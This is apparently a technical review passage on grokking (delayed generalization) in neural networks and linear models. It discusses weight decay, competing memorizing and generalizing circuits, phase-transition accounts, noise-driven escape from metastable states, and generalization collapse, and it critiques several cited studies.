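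### A delay without a barrier

Generalization can come late but gradually, even in linear regression rather than a deep network. Suppose a model has two inputs, and only the first varies in the training data, while both vary in new data. The true weight of the second input is 0, but its weight starts at 10 in training.

The training data have no effect on the second weight, so only weight decay changes it. With a learning rate of η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, that weight shrinks by 0.01% per step. The first weight fits the training data within about 100 steps. If the second input has variance 1, the squared error on new data is still 98 at that point and takes about 23,000 steps to fall to 1. If a prediction counts as correct when it is within 0.5 of the true value, accuracy is 4% after 100 steps, 11% after 10,000, 38% after 23,000 and 96% after 37,000.

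The delay is proportional to 1/(ηλ), so after any fixed number of steps the gap changes smoothly with λ. With unlimited training, though, every λ above zero removes the error completely and λ = 0 leaves all of it. The converged gap therefore jumps at λ = 0, even for a convex model. (The earlier continuity result for convex models covers only λ above zero.)

This example agrees with several findings. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) observed grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes, and induced it on algorithmic data by adding inputs with spurious information. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) cites a recent proof that ridge regression with weight decay can generalize late.

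Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, propose a similar explanation for neural networks. Training loss is typically L-shaped when plotted against the length of the weight vector, while test loss is U-shaped. A network whose weight vector is too long can therefore fit its training data right away but generalize only after weight decay has shortened the vector. Using this idea, they induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it on algorithmic data.

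### Two circuits that compete

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) offer a more specific explanation in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They suppose that a network contains two circuits, or internal mechanisms, that both fit the training data. One memorizes and the other generalizes. The generalizing circuit takes longer to learn but is more efficient, meaning it produces equally strong outputs with smaller weights. Weight decay therefore gradually shifts the network from the memorizing circuit to the generalizing one.

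Their toy model shows what λ does here. Let the circuits contribute amounts w_G and w_M to the correct output, and let P_G and P_M be the lengths of the weights they need for one unit of output. The penalty is then proportional to

P_G² w_G^(2/κ) + P_M² w_M^(2/κ)

where κ plays the role of depth, as in the chain of weights. For a fixed total output, the cheapest split depends on κ:

- If κ = 1, the circuits share the output in the ratio P_M² to P_G². A memorizing circuit that needs 10% longer weights still provides 45% of it.
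- If κ is 2 or more, the more efficient circuit provides all of it, so a tiny change in efficiency can switch the network from one circuit to the other.

The weight decay strength λ affects the total output but not how it is split between the memorizing and generalizing circuits. The split depends on the amount of data, because the memorizing circuit requires a larger weight norm for every extra example and the generalizing circuit does not. At some critical dataset size, the two circuits are equally efficient.

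Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113. They trained networks on the whole table until they generalized perfectly, then continued training on only part of it. When that part was below a critical size, the networks went back to memorizing and test accuracy fell almost to zero, an effect the researchers call ungrokking. The drop was sharp and occurred at the same dataset size for every weight decay they tried, as the theory predicts. Near the critical size, at least 6 of 200 networks trained from scratch ended with middling accuracy, 83% in one case, which suggests that the two circuits can also both contribute to the output.

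This is good evidence for something like Martin and Mahoney's phases. The critical dataset size acts as a critical load, and λ does not change it. Below that size, none of the weight decays tested kept the network from eventually memorizing, so the useful existence claim fails for that range of λ. Above it, λ mainly affects how long the network takes to generalize. The gap after full training therefore does not vary with λ, which satisfies the smoothness claim, but it changes abruptly with the amount of data.

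### Is grokking a phase transition?

In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) study what a network has learned once noisy training has settled. They vary the noise, the amount of data or the width, rather than the training time. In their first model, a student network learns from a teacher rule that is mostly linear with a small cubic part. Before the transition, every hidden neuron's overlap with the teacher's weights fluctuates around zero. At the transition, states in which a neuron matches the teacher become as likely as these, and some neurons jump to them while the rest do not. The researchers compare the matching neurons to droplets forming in a vapour.

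The transition depends on a single combination of settings:

u = n²σ_a²/(σ⁴dN)

where n is the number of examples, d the number of inputs, N the number of hidden neurons, σ² the noise level and σ_a² a measure of how large the output weights may be. The predicted critical value is about 30.2. With 3,000 examples, 150 inputs, 700 neurons and σ_a² = 8/700, this gives σ² = 0.18. In simulations, the transition was at about this noise level and became sharper as the researchers scaled up the model and data together. The phase maps of image classifiers lacked this kind of evidence.

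Even so, the network's error need not jump, because neurons switch a few at a time. When the average output starts to change, its slope changes suddenly, without a jump in its value. In their second model, which learns modular addition, the error falls by 30% while the noise σ² falls from 0.227 to 0.175. The theory is also seriously limited as an account of overfitting. Its main approximation replaces sums over training examples with averages over all possible inputs, which removes the gap between training and test error. However, the researchers report similar feature learning in finite datasets, where the gap exists.

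*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) disputes the claim that grokking is a first-order transition. For a one-layer transformer doing arithmetic modulo 67, it estimates the entropy, which is the logarithm of the volume of weight settings, at each combination of training loss and test accuracy. If the network had to cross a barrier, the entropy should dip somewhere between the memorizing and generalizing settings. The paper found no dip for the two tasks the network could learn. Among settings with the same low training loss, most generalized well.

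They compare memorization to glass, which forms when a liquid cools too fast for its molecules to arrange themselves into a crystal. Similarly, the optimizer lowers the training loss so quickly that the network ends up in a poor arrangement, where small gradients slow further progress. To test this, they built an optimizer that explores more widely. It generalized after about 2,000 steps, roughly as soon as the standard optimizer AdamW, but without a long period of memorization first.

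Zhang and colleagues go too far in saying that their results "overturn" the earlier conclusion. They acknowledge that they studied a different network on different tasks, and they looked for a transition as training loss falls, not as noise or data vary. Their map has only two coordinates, so it might not show a barrier along some other combination of weights. They also sampled weights within fixed bounds and used the training loss alone as the energy, so the map would not show a barrier created by the weight penalty itself.

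### Escape driven by noise

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) propose such a barrier in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*. As shown earlier, weight decay can create a metastable state in which a deep linear network lacks a feature. Ersoy and Wiesner suggest that grokking happens when the randomness of training finally pushes the network out of this state.

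The network has two hidden layers of ten neurons each and 170 weights, and the data contain two features of strength 0.9 and 0.8. Training used batches of 64 examples and a learning rate of 0.08. From ordinary random weights, the network learned both features in about 10 epochs. When it started from weights trained at a higher λ, which had kept only the stronger feature, it took about 5,500 epochs to learn the other. Starting with neither feature, it took more than 10,000 epochs to learn both, with a pause after the first.

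The paper gives λ for this experiment as 0.32 in the text and appendix but 0.03 in the figure caption. The researchers probably intended 0.32, because they also use it for their other measurements of the same escape. But that value conflicts with their explanation. By their own equations, learning the weaker feature lowers the total loss only when λ is below about 0.295. Between that value and about 0.35, a network that has already learned the feature can keep it, but only in a metastable state. At λ = 0.32, the global minimum is therefore the solution with one feature, although the researchers describe it as the one with both. Noise could still push the network from one feature to both, but the barrier in the opposite direction is only about a third as high, so the network should soon return. At λ = 0.03, the solution with both features is the global minimum, but the barrier to reaching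 it almost vanishes.

They also tested a standard law for escape over a barrier, which predicts that

ln(escape time) = constant + barrier × C × B/η

where B is the batch size, η the learning rate and C a constant that depends on how noisy the gradients are. Escape should therefore be exponentially faster with smaller batches or higher learning rates. With five learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.005 and 50 runs at each, a straight line fitted very well (R² = 0.991). But they kept the batch size at 64 throughout, so the fit doesn't test its predicted effect.

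The fitted barrier was 0.15, but the paper calculates only 0.003 for the easiest path. Its formula gives about 0.028 at λ = 0.32, which reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it. The paper attributes the mismatch to the many other directions in which the weights can move. In its formula, however, those directions change the constant, not the slope used to estimate the barrier.

In this first experiment, training and test error stayed high together, so it lacked the large gap between them that defines grokking. A second experiment, with only 25 training examples and λ = 0.0025, did produce a gap, which closed after about 1,500 epochs. But the stated batch size was again 64, so unless the researchers drew examples repeatedly, every step used all 25 and there was no batch noise to cause the escape.

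The experiments show that a network's starting state can delay learning several hundredfold at the same λ. They are weaker evidence about ordinary grokking, because Power and colleagues observed long delays from random starting weights, while this network needed a deliberately chosen starting state to produce them.

### Without weight decay

Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because the division example grokked without it. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that gradient descent itself may also favour efficient circuits.

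*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) explains why grokking often fails without weight decay (λ = 0). Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its outputs, which doesn't change any prediction. The loss compares the exponential of the correct output with the sum of the exponentials of all outputs. When the correct output exceeds the others by about 16, their terms are too small to change that sum in 32-bit arithmetic. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and much of the gradient disappears.

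When the exponential in the softmax was replaced with a function that grows more slowly, networks that had previously only memorized grokked without any regularization, even as their weights grew. Removing the part of each update that only scales up the outputs also let the networks generalize, with almost no delay. So in these tasks, a small λ helps partly because it keeps the outputs from growing large enough to cause rounding errors.

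Generalization can also disappear later. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for ten million steps. Without weight decay, test accuracy peaked at about a million steps and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. With weight decay of λ = 0.01, test accuracy dropped slightly from its peak and then stayed nearly level for a long time.

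With λ = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.0005, the memory 1/(ηλ) is 200,000 steps, only a fiftieth of the run. Even weak regularization can therefore matter a great deal if training lasts long enough. Without weight decay, the gap is large after 100,000 steps, smaller after a million and large again after ten million, so stopping either too early or too late leaves a large gap.

Prakash and Martin found that the collapse came with very heavy tails in the spectra of the weight matrices, and proposed them as a warning sign that needs no test data. They don't know exactly what the affected layers overfit. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* describes a similar late collapse in transformers, but in that case the heavy tails formed when grokking began. So the collapse may be more general than the warning sign.

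### Does this happen outside small tasks?

Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic, but most clear examples require special conditions. Prakash and Martin, for example, used few images and multiplied the starting weights by eight. In modular addition, the delay depends on how the numbers are encoded. When Prieto and colleagues replaced the usual 113-position input for each number with a random 14-bit code, memorizing became harder, and training and test accuracy rose together. Power and colleagues found that the two curves also stay closer together with more training data.

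Varma and colleagues give a good reason to expect smoother behaviour in realistic tasks. The sharp transition they describe requires one group of circuits that memorize and another that generalize, with nothing in between. A language model has to learn spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and the circuits for these probably differ widely in efficiency and in how quickly the model learns them. Many small transitions at different times could add up to gradual improvement.

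Late generalization is hard to rule out in large models because testing for it takes so much compute. In the division example, generalization took about 1,000 times as many steps as memorization. A language model that overfits after 16 passes over its data might in principle recover after 16,000, but Kim and colleagues prevented the overfitting within 8 to 16 passes by using stronger weight decay.
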